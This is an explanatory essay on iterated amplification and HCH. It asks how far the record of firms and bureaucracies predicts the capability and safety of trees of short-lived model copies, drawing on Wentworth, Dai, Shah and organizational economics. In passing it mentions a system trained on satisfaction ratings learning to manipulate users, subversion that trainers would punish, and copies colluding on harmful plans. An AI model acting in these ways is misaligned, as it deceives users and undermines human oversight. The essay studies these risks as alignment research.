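# How human organizations differ from trees of short-lived identical reasoning copies

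## Amplification trees and why they are compared with firms

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training artificial intelligence on questions that no person could answer or check alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed the method, hoped it would produce systems that are far more capable than their trainers but still try to do what the trainers want.

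Iterated amplification gets its capability from dividing a task among many limited reasoners. Firms, ministries and laboratories also divide work this way, and both supporters and critics of the proposal use them as evidence. But a tree of copies differs from a firm in several large ways. Whether the record of human organizations is a good guide to what such a tree could do, or to whether it would be safe, depends on which of those differences matter.

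Amplification is meant to address a shortage of feedback. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that a model can only learn a task if someone or something can tell it how well it is doing, and that nobody can do so in time for tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, whose results take about ten years to come in. Quick substitutes tend to go wrong. For example, a system trained to raise users' satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate the users. Amplification builds the missing feedback from answers to smaller questions that a person can handle.

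### Humans consulting HCH

The idealized version goes back to a short post that Christiano wrote in January 2016 and put up again, under his forum name, as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. Imagine a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had the machine to consult. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult the machine too, and reach another imitated Hugh, who can do the same. Christiano named this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself. In symbols, if H(q, M) is Hugh's answer to question q when he may put further questions to a machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

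HCH(q) = H(q, HCH) for every question q.

The equation does not guarantee an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of Hughs never ends and no work gets done. The chain ends if he answers the questions he can and splits up only the ones he can't. Christiano conceded to a commenter that when the chain never ends, many different machines satisfy the definition, and some may be bad. The commenter's example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer.

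An amplification tree is any arrangement, ideal or real, in which a reasoner answers a question by delegating parts of it to copies of itself, which may delegate in turn. Each copy is a single run of the reasoner. The copy at the top, the root, receives the original question and gives the final answer. *Factored Cognition*, by the nonprofit Ought, which tested the idea with human participants, presents it as a thought experiment. The reader has fifteen minutes for a task and may hand up to 100 pieces of it to assistants who are exactly as able and motivated as the reader, and so fast that their answers arrive immediately. In the next step, each assistant also gets 100 assistants.

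A real tree needs a limit, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses a budget. The root starts with a fixed number of calls to further copies and gives each copy it consults a share of them. HCH is the case with an unlimited budget.

A real tree also has to use a model's prediction of what Hugh would say, and Christiano noted that this means the tree can't be more capable than the predictor. He did not know whether it would be equally capable, or whether its answers would still reflect Hugh's judgment. He thought a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable and more likely to serve Hugh's interests.

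### Amplify, distill, repeat

The training loop approaches the ideal step by step. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a cycle that fits on one line:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is a human and A[n] is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the human together with many copies of that model. Distillation trains a new, faster model to imitate the output of the group, and copies of this new model are used in the next tree. In Cotra's example, the human is a personal assistant who has one copy find a time for the client's team meetings, another choose lunch and a third balance the budget. The next model learns to do their combined work in a single step.

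Christiano and colleagues start with a model that answers at random, so in the first round the person in effect works alone. If the person always asks ten subquestions and distillation loses nothing, the first trained model matches one person, the second matches a person with ten assistants (11 people), and the third matches a person with ten assistants who each have ten of their own (111 people). The final model does not delegate, though. It is trained only on the tree's answers, so it may reach them by a quite different route.

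Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero uses a slow search through possible moves to improve on a neural network's first guess, then trains the network to predict what the search would have found. Unlike Go, which has rules that determine the winner, amplification has no outside score, and what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the replies.

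Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls it a common misconception that the loop consists only of imitation. The trainers would also reward the model for actions they approve of, question it at random about its reasons and punish it heavily for any sign of subversion.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments could not show whether people can split up the messy tasks the method is meant for.

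### Why each copy has so little time

An employee may spend a month on a report. A copy gets fifteen minutes in Ought's version, and a day in the version that Christiano discussed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk and a critic of the proposal. The main reason for the short runs is that a model needs many recorded cases of a person going from a question to an answer before it can imitate that person, and long cases are slow to collect. Even the toy puzzles took thousands of cases. A thousand eight-hour working days yield 32,000 cases of fifteen minutes, 1,000 cases of a day, or about 50 cases of a month. According to Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano himself explained that the trainers could not get enough labeled cases with month-long runs.

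Another reason to start the loop with a model that has little time to reflect is safety. Zhu's FAQ suggests that such a model is too limited to do anything dangerous that its overseer would fail to recognize.

The time limit covers a copy's own thinking but not the wait for answers to its subquestions. In the ideal tree those answers arrive instantly, but a real person can keep thinking about the problem while waiting, and that time doesn't count toward the limit. Ought therefore preferred to bring in a new person after each subquestion, who would continue from the written notes. One "copy" in such a trial may be several people working in turn, each of whom knows the previous person's thinking only from the notes.

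### One question through a tree

For example, a town might have to decide whether to replace or repair an old road bridge. The root receives the question with a file of inspection reports, budgets and traffic counts that is too thick to read in fifteen minutes. It asks one copy about cost and another about risk, and each of them asks two more subquestions, which makes a tree of depth two with seven copies. The figures below are fictional. The split follows an example by Christiano and colleagues, who divide a choice between two transit designs into usefulness, cost and possible problems.

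| Copy | Question it sees | Answer it returns | What it never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Should the town replace the bridge or repair it? | Replace it | That the piers are damaged |
| Cost | What would each option cost over thirty years? | Repair 9 million, replacement 10.5 million | The chance of a closure |
| Cost, new bridge | What do towns pay to build and maintain a bridge of this length? | 9 million, then 50,000 a year | That repair is an option |
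| Cost, old bridge | What would the budgeted repairs cost, and upkeep after that? | 3 million, then 200,000 a year | That the piers are damaged |
| Risk | If the town repairs the bridge, how likely is a closure within ten years? | About one chance in four | What anything costs |
| Risk, inspection | What damage did the inspectors find? | The river has undermined two of the four piers | Why anyone is asking |
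| Risk, past cases | How often do repaired bridges with undermined piers close within ten years? | About one in four | Which bridge it concerns |

The cost copy adds thirty years of upkeep to each price and reports two totals to the root. According to the subanswers, replacement costs 1.5 million more, and repair leaves a one-in-four chance of a closure. The root then judges whether avoiding that risk is worth 1.5 million, which is a question of value. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn to make such judgments from the way people combine subanswers, while it also learns to make sophisticated decisions. Once the root has answered, all seven copies end, and the town's question and the root's answer become one training example among many.

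Undermined piers probably make the repair cost more than 3 million, but the copy that priced the repair was never told about them. The risk copy was told, but it passed up only a probability, so the root never learned about them. The root could have guarded against this by asking for reasons along with each answer, or by starting a fresh copy to look for anything that might make the repair estimate too low. It can do little else in the basic tree, because each question goes down once, each answer comes up once, and copies in different branches have no contact. Copies may also repeat each other's work. A commenter on Christiano's post remarked that a tree looking for a mathematical proof might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

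Christiano also described a less restrictive version, strong HCH, in which a copy remains available after it answers. Whoever consulted it holds a reference to it, can send it more messages, and can pass the reference on to other copies. In Ought's example, an agent that has just worked out the size of a football field is asked "What about a soccer field?", which makes sense only to someone who remembers the first question. A copy may also ask a second copy to let two others debate a point and report their arguments. References can also stand for data, so a copy can send a whole book down the tree without reading it. Some descriptions add a shared memory that every copy can read and write.

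With these powers, the root in the bridge example could ask the risk copy what "one in four" was based on, learn about the piers, and have the cost copy recalculate. An objection to the basic tree, such as that its members cannot talk things over, may therefore fail against strong HCH. The cost copy would still not be quite like a human colleague, because the system saves its state after each message and the root can return to any saved state any number of times, including the one from before the copy heard about the piers.

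### The firm as a comparison

Since the puzzle experiments left open whether people can split up real tasks, Christiano and colleagues turned to human organizations for support, as Cotra did with her example of chief executives who delegate. Yudkowsky's name for the tree, a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", turns the same comparison against it. (The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for handling Chinese text and understands none of it.)

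In this comparison, a firm is a group of people who stay for years, hold different jobs, are paid, answer to superiors and have legal duties. Government agencies and hospitals fit this description well enough. Suppose the town hires an engineering firm. The engineer who inspects the piers would be in a different position from any of the seven copies. She may have worked on the town's last bridge, and may have lunch with the colleague who prices the repair. She wants a promotion, and her employer might earn more from a replacement than from a repair, but she could lose her license for signing a false report.

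| | Firm | Basic amplification tree |
|---|---|---|
| Personal interests | Members have careers, pay and rivalries of their own | The design gives a copy a question to answer and no pay or career |
| Memory | Members stay for years and remember earlier work | A copy ends once it has answered |
| Learning | Members can spend years learning a job and how it fits the whole | A copy has minutes or a day, plus whatever the reasoner already knew |
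| Expertise | Members differ in training, experience and outlook | All copies are the same reasoner |
| Cost and number | Each new member needs a salary and time to settle in | Each new copy needs computing time, and the number can be very large |
| Outside checks | Courts, regulators, auditors and journalists can step in | Only other copies, and whoever runs the tree, look at the work |

The AI systems in use in 2026 fall between amplification trees and firms. A team of language-model agents often consists of many runs of one model, with a lead run that hands out pieces of the job and collects the results, and to that extent it is an amplification tree. But developers often give the agents files for keeping notes between sessions. They also assign roles such as programmer or reviewer and let a single agent work for hours. Such a team has some of a firm's memory and division of labor, though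 the programmer and the reviewer may still be the same model with different instructions.

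## The arguments from human organizations and what makes a difference matter

Supporters and critics of amplification draw opposite lessons about trees from the record of firms, agencies and other human organizations. Supporters point to how much groups achieve that no member could achieve alone, while critics observe that groups tend to divide up intellectual work badly.

### The hopeful argument

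Spelled out, the supporters' argument runs as follows:

1. Organizations of limited people outperform individuals.
2. They do so without becoming dangerous optimizers, that is, systems that pursue a goal so effectively that they harm whoever is in the way and resist attempts to stop them.
3. Amplification trees resemble organizations.
4. So trees may be both capable and safe.

The conclusion depends on two inferences. The capability inference is from how well organizations perform to how well a tree would perform. The safety inference is from how often organizations pursue harmful ends to whether a tree would. An objection to one may not affect the other.

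Almost everyone agrees that organizations can do things individuals can't, such as build an airliner. But John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, doubts that this supports the case for the tree. He points out that a group of 100 people can always match what one person does in a month by letting one member do the whole job. The group's success would then not depend on dividing the job into small pieces. A tree doesn't have this option, because no copy works for a month. The argument therefore needs the narrower premise that organizations outperform individuals even when no member does a large share of the thinking.

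The evidence for the narrower premise is thinner. Wentworth grants that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well. According to figures from one of his readers, the sale price of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees, and nearly all of those worth over $100 million have more than 100 people. Wentworth replied that success probably causes the hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Another reader suggested that a small team often builds the product that earns the money, and the company then hires others for the remaining work. Headcount also doesn't show how a company divided its thinking.

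Existing firms are also a biased sample. The reader with the startup figures later wondered whether big companies are by definition working on problems that divide well, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire more people. If so, their success shows that some problems divide well but is weak evidence about the rest. A company can avoid businesses that don't suit a large staff, but a tree has to respond to whatever question it receives.

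The premise about dangerous optimizers is false if it means that organizations never become dangerous. Tobacco companies disputed for decades that smoking causes cancer. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Governments have carried out mass murder through ordinary offices with files and timetables. These cases are consistent with a weaker version of the premise, that most organizations don't become dangerous and that growing more capable doesn't by itself turn an organization against the public. The weaker version is less reassuring, because a developer who plans to rely heavily on one system needs better odds than "most".

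Another relevant difference is that the people in charge in the cases above wanted the harmful result, or wanted something else, such as profit, enough to accept it. A tree that imitates a malicious person would presumably be dangerous too, but the proposal starts from a person who means well. The strongest evidence against the proposal would be organizations in which nearly everyone meant well but which still pursued something terrible. Such cases are hard to identify because almost every organization mixes good intentions with private interests.

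Organizations may also be safe partly because they coordinate poorly. A company that can barely get its departments to talk to each other will probably also be bad at carrying out a harmful plan. A tree that coordinated much better than any company would lose this protection. The two halves of the hopeful conclusion are therefore in some tension, because the further a tree exceeds what organizations can do, the less we can infer about its safety from their record.

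Some organizations resemble a tree more closely than a typical firm does. Wentworth's example is government intelligence, where a large staff exists to inform the decisions of the person at the top. In his experience, such organizations are as dysfunctional as any other bureaucracy.

### Wentworth's argument from interfaces

Wentworth made the best-known case against the proposal in a forum post of August 2022. He called it a rant, and said that it deliberately gave a one-sided view, harsher than what he would conclude on reflection. His argument depends on the idea of an interface, a way of dividing a task so that whoever does one part needs to know little about the others. In premises:

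1. Organizations divide intellectual work badly, because good interfaces are scarce.
2. Trees need the same interfaces.
3. So trees will divide intellectual work badly too.

Unlike the hopeful argument, this one is mainly about capability. A tree that divides work badly might give dangerous advice or might just be useless.

Wentworth had explained the scarcity two years earlier, in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* (2020), where "interface" covers anything that translates between two structures. He borrows an example from the design writer Don Norman, whose refrigerator had one control for the freezer and another for the fresh food. It had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, so each control changed the temperature in both compartments. For the same reason, two people who divided the labor, one looking after the freezer and the other the fresh food, would keep undoing each other's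 work, however helpful they tried to be.

His example from office life is a conversation he overheard between a designer and an engineer. The designer wanted one part of a web page at the top and everything else left where it was. The engineer replied that this would push everything else down. They went on like this for about half an hour, though neither had anything to gain from the misunderstanding. It turned out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down.

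Wentworth argues that good interfaces are scarce in general by looking at what people pay for them. Tax accountants, contract lawyers and programmers all translate between what a client wants and a system the client doesn't understand, and they are expensive. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* (2020), a companion essay, applies the same reasoning to managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers. But high pay can have other causes, such as the license that lawyers need or the say that senior managers have over their own salaries. A reader of the companion essay pointed out that coordinators also depend on trust, credentials, money and personal contacts, which are also scarce. A copy would need few of these, so the salaries are weak evidence about trees of copies.

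The failures that Wentworth describes are better evidence. At a car dealership, the marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when a customer calls. The two departments rarely talk, though neither is hiding anything. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, the army and the marines had incompatible radios. According to the essay, an army officer who wanted to reach the marines had to find a pay phone and go through Fort Bragg, in North Carolina.

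The radio case has little bearing on a tree, because copies of one model wouldn't normally have incompatible equipment. The dealership case is much closer. In the bridge example, the copy that priced the repair had no reason to ask about damaged piers, just as a salesperson doesn't ask about an advertisement she has never heard of.

Wentworth also cites a trial by Ought that resembled a tree more than a firm. Participants each worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for a few minutes and left notes for the next person. A participant told him that people spent most of their time catching up and often repeated work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. The trial supports the claim that people find it hard to divide such problems, at least when turns are very short and no procedure is agreed in advance.

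In an earlier exchange about HCH, one commenter argued that poor interfaces would make a tree wasteful rather than incapable. A tree with an unlimited budget could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing each other. Wentworth answered that some kinds of work can't be delegated at all. If the root can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, it probably can't tell who is qualified to judge them either, and asking more copies leaves it with the same problem. He added that a written question is already an imperfect version of what the person wanted to know, and passing it on unchanged to a thousand teams doesn't fix that.

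The commenter did not claim that HCH could solve every problem, but he saw no strong reason to expect a wrong or harmful answer when a careful tree could admit its limits and suggest what else to try. Wentworth worried mainly about using trees to solve AI alignment. He argued that alignment contains a great many subproblems, and that a single one that people can't divide without missing something crucial would be enough to ruin the result. A tree that recognizes such a subproblem would only leave the result unfinished, making it less capable than its designers hoped, but a tree that fails to notice may return a confident wrong answer.

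### The replies to Wentworth

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, replied that Wentworth was carrying intuitions about human institutions over to a new setting without saying why they should still hold. He named two differences:

- Real people have different interests and values, even if most of them are consciously trying to help.
- Real people are expensive, so institutions have to economize on them. Dai asked whether coordination would still be scarce if one could cheaply add more coordinators.

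Dai said in the same discussion that he was pretty skeptical of HCH himself, for this and other reasons, but he objected that Wentworth was more confident than the evidence from institutions allowed.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Dai that the differences were large, and listed three:

- Typical people in typical bureaucracies don't seem to be aligned with the goals that the bureaucracy is supposed to pursue.
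- A tree uses one model for every position, so its designers can work out an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere, whereas an organization has to teach it to each member.
- After 100 rounds of training in which each copy can ask two subquestions, the system approximates a bureaucracy of 2^100 members, far larger than any human one.

A later comment in the thread adds a fourth: the outside world imposes rules on large, powerful organizations that small teams can ignore, and presumably wouldn't impose them on a tree. Shah later counted this among his own reasons for optimism.

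Shah thought the dispute came from how much weight each side gave to the differences, and that the two sides didn't disagree much about the facts. Before anyone had run Ought's trial, he had predicted that people would struggle to explain their progress to each other and that one participant might solve the puzzle alone.

Wentworth argued that a difference matters only if it removes the main bottleneck holding back existing institutions. He thought that differing interests were mostly irrelevant in practice, gave some weight to the cost of people, accepted the point about reusable procedures, and expected greater size to make things worse. He also argued that because the copies in most of these proposals imitate people, one should expect them to have people's problems until someone shows otherwise.

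### When a difference matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions. Someone who designs a tree can borrow the idea of an auditor from a firm, try it out and drop it if it fails. The idea only has to be worth testing. But both arguments above use the firm to justify a conclusion, which requires more than an idea worth testing.

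In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse divided an analogy between two things into three parts. The positive analogy is the properties they are known to share, the negative analogy is the properties known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the properties not yet known to be either. Her example was the model of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. Gas molecules move and collide like the balls (positive) but have no color (negative), and physicists used the model to look for other properties the two might share (neutral).

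Firms and trees both divide tasks among limited reasoners, which is part of the positive analogy. Their differences in pay, memory, learning, expertise, number and outside checks are part of the negative analogy. The neutral analogy includes whether a tree would perform as well as a good firm and whether it would be as safe, and each argument is meant to settle part of it.

Counting similarities between organizations and trees of copies doesn't show that a conclusion about one holds for the other. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that two things can share many properties without this giving any reason to think they share a particular further one. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha (2009) asks for a clearly stated relationship that can be generalized. In an argument about why organizations succeed or fail, that relationship is causal, so whoever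 makes the argument has to say what produces the result in organizations and why the same cause would operate in a tree.

A difference between human organizations and trees of copies is relevant to an argument from one to the other if it affects the cause of the result being carried over. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by blocking a certain enzyme. The result is a good guide to people if people have the same enzyme and it does the same job in them. A missing enzyme would be a relevant difference, but a missing tail would not, because the drug doesn't work through the tail. For organizations, too, a difference may be relevant to one result and irrelevant to another. Suppose the engineer who inspects a bridge's piers has lunch with the colleague who prices the repair, which copies don't do. This difference matters if the colleague learns about the piers over lunch, but not if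 the firm gets its estimates right because it requires a written report on the piers before anyone prices the work.

By this standard, Dai was right to ask why the failures of organizations would carry over to trees, and Wentworth did give a reason. He argues that organizations fail because it is hard to divide a problem into parts that people can work on without knowing each other's part, and that nothing in a tree's design makes such divisions easier to find. A critic can reply that something else causes the failures, or that the tree's design does affect this cause, but it isn't enough to point out that copies are unlike employees.

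Wentworth's requirement that a difference remove the main bottleneck is stricter than Bartha's, and it fits only some cases. A bakery with a single oven won't produce more bread by hiring bakers. If interfaces limit organizations in the same way, using copies with no careers to protect will help little. But an organization may also have several faults that each do damage separately. Suppose misunderstandings spoil 30% of the reports that reach a manager, and ambition independently leads people to distort 30%. Then 49% of reports arrive sound. Without the ambition, 70% would, even with misunderstandings just as common. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how organizations actually fail.

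A single difference can also strengthen either the capability inference or the safety inference while weakening the other. For example, a copy ends once it has answered, whereas part of a firm's competence comes from people who remember what went wrong last time. To the extent that such people explain why firms do well, firms' success is a worse guide to how well a tree without them would do.

The copies' lack of memory may have the opposite effect on safety. One reason organizations don't carry out harmful plans more often is that such plans usually need many people to cooperate and keep quiet for a long time. Copies that last fifteen minutes and remember nothing should find this even harder. If that obstacle is a large part of what keeps organizations safe, their record becomes a better guide to the tree's safety, or even understates it. But memory also helps people notice a slow drift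 toward something harmful, so the net effect is uncertain. Still, the objection that copies have no memory is a reason to doubt what the comparison with firms suggests about capability, and perhaps a reason to trust what it suggests about safety.

### How much a doubtful comparison is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to weigh evidence that may or may not carry over to trees. Let E be favorable evidence from human organizations, for example that research groups that divide up questions do better than people who work alone. I'll use invented numbers. If the cause of the groups' success carries over to trees, E has a probability of 0.9 when trees work and 0.3 when they don't. If the cause doesn't carry over, E is unrelated to whether trees work, and its probability is 0.6 either way.

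Let c be the probability that the cause carries over, and assume that it is the same whether or not trees work. Then:

P(E if trees work) = 0.9c + 0.6(1 − c)

P(E if trees don't work) = 0.3c + 0.6(1 − c)

The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, which simplifies to (2 + c)/(2 − c). The new odds that trees work are the old odds times this ratio. The last column below shows the result for someone who began at 50%.

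| Chance that the cause carries over | P(E) if trees work | P(E) if they don't | Likelihood ratio | New probability that trees work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 50% |

If this person sees a 50% chance that the cause carries over, the evidence shifts their view half as far as it would if the cause were certain to carry over. A relevant difference therefore seldom makes the record of organizations worthless, and someone who accepts several of the differences on Dai's and Shah's lists may still have to give that record some weight.

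Capability and safety each need their own value of c. Someone might start at 50% for both, then revise them because copies keep no memory. They might lower to 20% the chance that the cause of firms' success carries over, and raise to 80% the chance that the cause of firms' relative harmlessness does. If the evidence about safety were as strong as the evidence in the table, its ratio would then be 2.33, compared with 1.22 for capability.

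The same calculation applies to Wentworth's evidence, with the probabilities swapped. If the failures of organizations have a probability of 0.3 if trees work and 0.9 if they don't, the ratio is one third when the cause is certain to carry over to trees, 0.6 when the chance is 50%, and 1 when it is zero. Doubts about the comparison can therefore raise the ratio to 1 but no higher. Even if Dai and Shah were entirely right that the failures of bureaucracies have no bearing on trees, someone who began 50% confident that trees work would be no more confident than before. To become more confident, they would need a reason to think that the differences make trees better than organizations, or evidence about trees themselves.

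## Personal interests and shared goals

Dai's first objection to Wentworth was that the members of a real institution have different interests. Two employees may compete for one promotion, and a department head may want a larger budget whether or not the firm needs the department. If conflicts like these cause most of the waste in organizations, a tree of copies with the same goal could avoid most of it, and the failures of bureaucracies would be weak evidence that the tree would fail. Economists have studied this explanation of waste for decades, but some have also studied groups that do badly without any conflict.

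### Why economists look to differing interests

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. If markets coordinate people well, a manufacturer could buy every hour of work under a separate contract and employ nobody. Coase answered that using a market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. Someone has to find out prices, negotiate, and draw up a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

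This argument holds even if nobody cheats. Two strangers with the best intentions would still have to find each other and settle on a price. Later economists, especially Oliver Williamson, put more weight on opportunism. For example, a supplier who builds a machine that only one customer can use has to worry that the customer will demand a lower price once the machine is in place. *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat* (Foss and Weber, 2016) explains hierarchies less by opportunism and more by bounded rationality, the limits on what people can notice and work out, including their biases and the different ways they frame a situation.

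In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz analyzed conflicts within a working group. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. An observer can count the crates but can't tell how hard each man lifted, so each can ease off a little and let the other bear part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz propose a monitor who watches the workers and can replace them. Since the monitor may slack off too, he should keep whatever money remains after he has paid everyone else. On this account, bosses supervise and keep the profit because people in a group don't want quite the same thing.

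### Ten people who split the proceeds

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) showed that a group without a monitor can't solve the problem by changing how it divides its earnings, as long as the members divide all of them among themselves. (Economists use "moral hazard" to mean the carelessness of someone who doesn't bear its full consequences.)

Consider a team of ten whose output is the sum of their efforts. An effort of e costs the member who makes it e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. In his lecture notes, Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, lets pay depend only on total output, because nobody can observe anything else. If the ten split the output equally, member i ends up with

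(e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀)/10 − eᵢ²/2

One more unit of effort adds one unit to the team's output but only 0.1 to the member's own share. At effort e, that extra unit also takes e from the member's payoff. A member who cares only about his own payoff therefore stops at an effort of 0.1. The team then produces 1 unit and each member receives 0.1. Subtracting 0.005 for each member's effort leaves a surplus of 0.095 per head.

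For the team as a whole, an extra unit of effort is worth a full unit of output, so the efficient effort is 1. The team would then produce 10 units, and each member would receive 1, pay 0.5 in effort and keep 0.5. By choosing 0.1, the members lose 81% of the surplus they could have had, although they are equally able and nobody is missing any information. The loss grows with the size of the team:

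| Members | Effort each one chooses | Surplus per head | Share of the possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 2% |

Unequal shares don't help, because each member would choose the efficient effort only if they gained a full dollar from every extra dollar the team earns. A team of ten would have to pay its members ten dollars for each extra dollar it earned.

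Holmstrom's solution is to bring in someone outside the team, such as an owner, so that the members' pay no longer has to add up to the output. The notes titled *Holmstrom (1999)* give one pay rule that does this. The members split the output if it reaches the efficient level of 10, and otherwise each loses the entire shortfall. If they produce 9.9, each receives 0.9 instead of 1, and the owner keeps the remaining 0.9. Each member now bears the full loss from his own slacking, so he chooses an effort of 1. Holmstrom concluded that firms with partly separate owners and workers have an advantage over partnerships. Large teams may still be at a disadvantage. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts when the boss sees only the joint output, and that data from a US population survey fit this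 result.

Copies that all value the team's total output would need no such contract. Each would weigh a full unit of output against the burden of producing it and choose an effort of 1, whether the team had ten members or a million. If Holmstrom's problem is the main reason large organizations disappoint, their record is a poor guide to what a large tree of copies could do.

Most of the loss can disappear even when the members' interests only partly coincide. Suppose that each of the ten cares half as much about every teammate's payoff as about his own. Each then chooses an effort of 0.55, which raises the surplus per head to about 0.40 and removes three quarters of the loss. A team of people who like each other and believe in the work may therefore already have most of this benefit of shared goals.

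### What a shared goal leaves unsolved

In *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, Garicano and Prat (2011) distinguish two obstacles, conflicts of interest and the time and energy people need to talk, read and think even when they all want the same thing. Economists have studied the second less, and much of their work on it goes back to team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began developing in the 1950s. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Copies of one model could fit this definition better than any group of people.

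In the mathematical version, the world is in some state x, which no member sees in full. Member i receives a signal yᵢ that depends on x and follows a rule that turns the signal into an action aᵢ. The team's payoff is a function ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ), and every member wants to maximize its expected value. As Garicano and Prat explain, giving one member better information can then never lower the best payoff the team can reach, since he could ignore it. This isn't true among rivals. But a team may have a set of rules that no member can improve on by changing only his own, even though the team could do better if several members changed theirs together.

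For example, suppose a town assigns each of its two bridges to a different copy. Both copies care only about the town, but each learns only whether its own bridge is damaged. Each bridge has a 50% chance of damage, independently of the other. Closing a damaged bridge for repairs is worth 3 to the town, and closing a sound one is worth nothing. Closing both at once cuts the town in half, a loss of 8.

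| What the copies have | What they do | Average value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| All the information | They close one damaged bridge, if there is one | 2.25 |
| No contact, different instructions | One closes its bridge if damaged, the other never does | 1.5 |
| No contact, the same instructions | Each closes its bridge if damaged | 1.0 |

The town loses 0.75 because neither copy knows whether the other's bridge is damaged, and another 0.5 if nobody has told them who should act. A single message from the first copy, reporting whether its bridge is damaged, would recover the whole 1.25 because the second copy would then know when to wait. Team theory can't settle whether the message is worth sending, because it compares the benefits of different ways to share information but treats the resources each one uses as given.

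Real AI agents can have the problem in the last row. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. To complete all eight of its jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same random number. In others, each agent saw a different number, which gave the agents a way to differ from each other but no new motive. For one model, the total number of requests for A was almost the same with different numbers (158 out of 216) as with the same number (160). But the different numbers changed how each group split its requests between A and B, and nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs.

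Team theory also has a result close to Wentworth's point about interfaces. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Jacques Crémer in which a firm must group its units into divisions. Each division sees what happens to its own units, but the firm must fix the transfers between divisions in advance. The best grouping makes these transfers as predictable as possible. Everyone in the model wants the lowest total cost, but the firm still loses whenever something unexpected in one division matters to another. Sharing that goal doesn't prevent these losses if no grouping keeps the surprises inside a division.

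### Dai and Wentworth on credit

Dai based his view on the theory of the firm. He said that economists' explanations of inefficiency all depend on participants having different interests, and that all or most of the inefficiency would disappear if participants had the same interests. Even the existence of large hierarchical firms would become puzzling. He was right about models like Holmstrom's, but Marschak and Radner's models contain plenty of inefficiency even though their participants have no conflicting interests.

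Economists have written more about conflicts of interest. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, divide failures into those where people don't want to act in the organization's interest and those where they don't know how. The first kind takes up four of their five main sections. It includes the collapse of financial companies such as AIG, where short-term rewards encouraged people to take risks that endangered the company. It also includes the failure of established airlines to build low-cost subsidiaries, which Garicano and Rayo trace to rivalries between groups inside the company. The second kind includes mergers in which the two staffs misunderstood each other because each had its own jargon. But they chose cases that illustrate the available models and advise readers to treat the cases as parables, so the proportions in their survey mostly reflect what economists have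 studied.

Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same literature. He thought that a major limit on organizations is credit assignment, which means working out which people and decisions deserve credit for a result. He argued that this information matters at least as much as the rewards economists usually focus on, because a group can't do more of what works until it knows what worked. He made a similar argument about prices. One part of an organization can learn from a price how much a resource is worth to the other parts, which is useful even if they all have the same goal.

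A reader supported him with a story about a shared house in the early months of the pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating over who could meet whom and what to do with takeaway food. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked, as long as they estimated the risk they had brought home and paid the house a dollar for each unit of it. The negotiations mostly stopped. The housemates had trusted each other to report honestly all along, so the payments helped mainly by showing each person how much a dinner out would affect the others.

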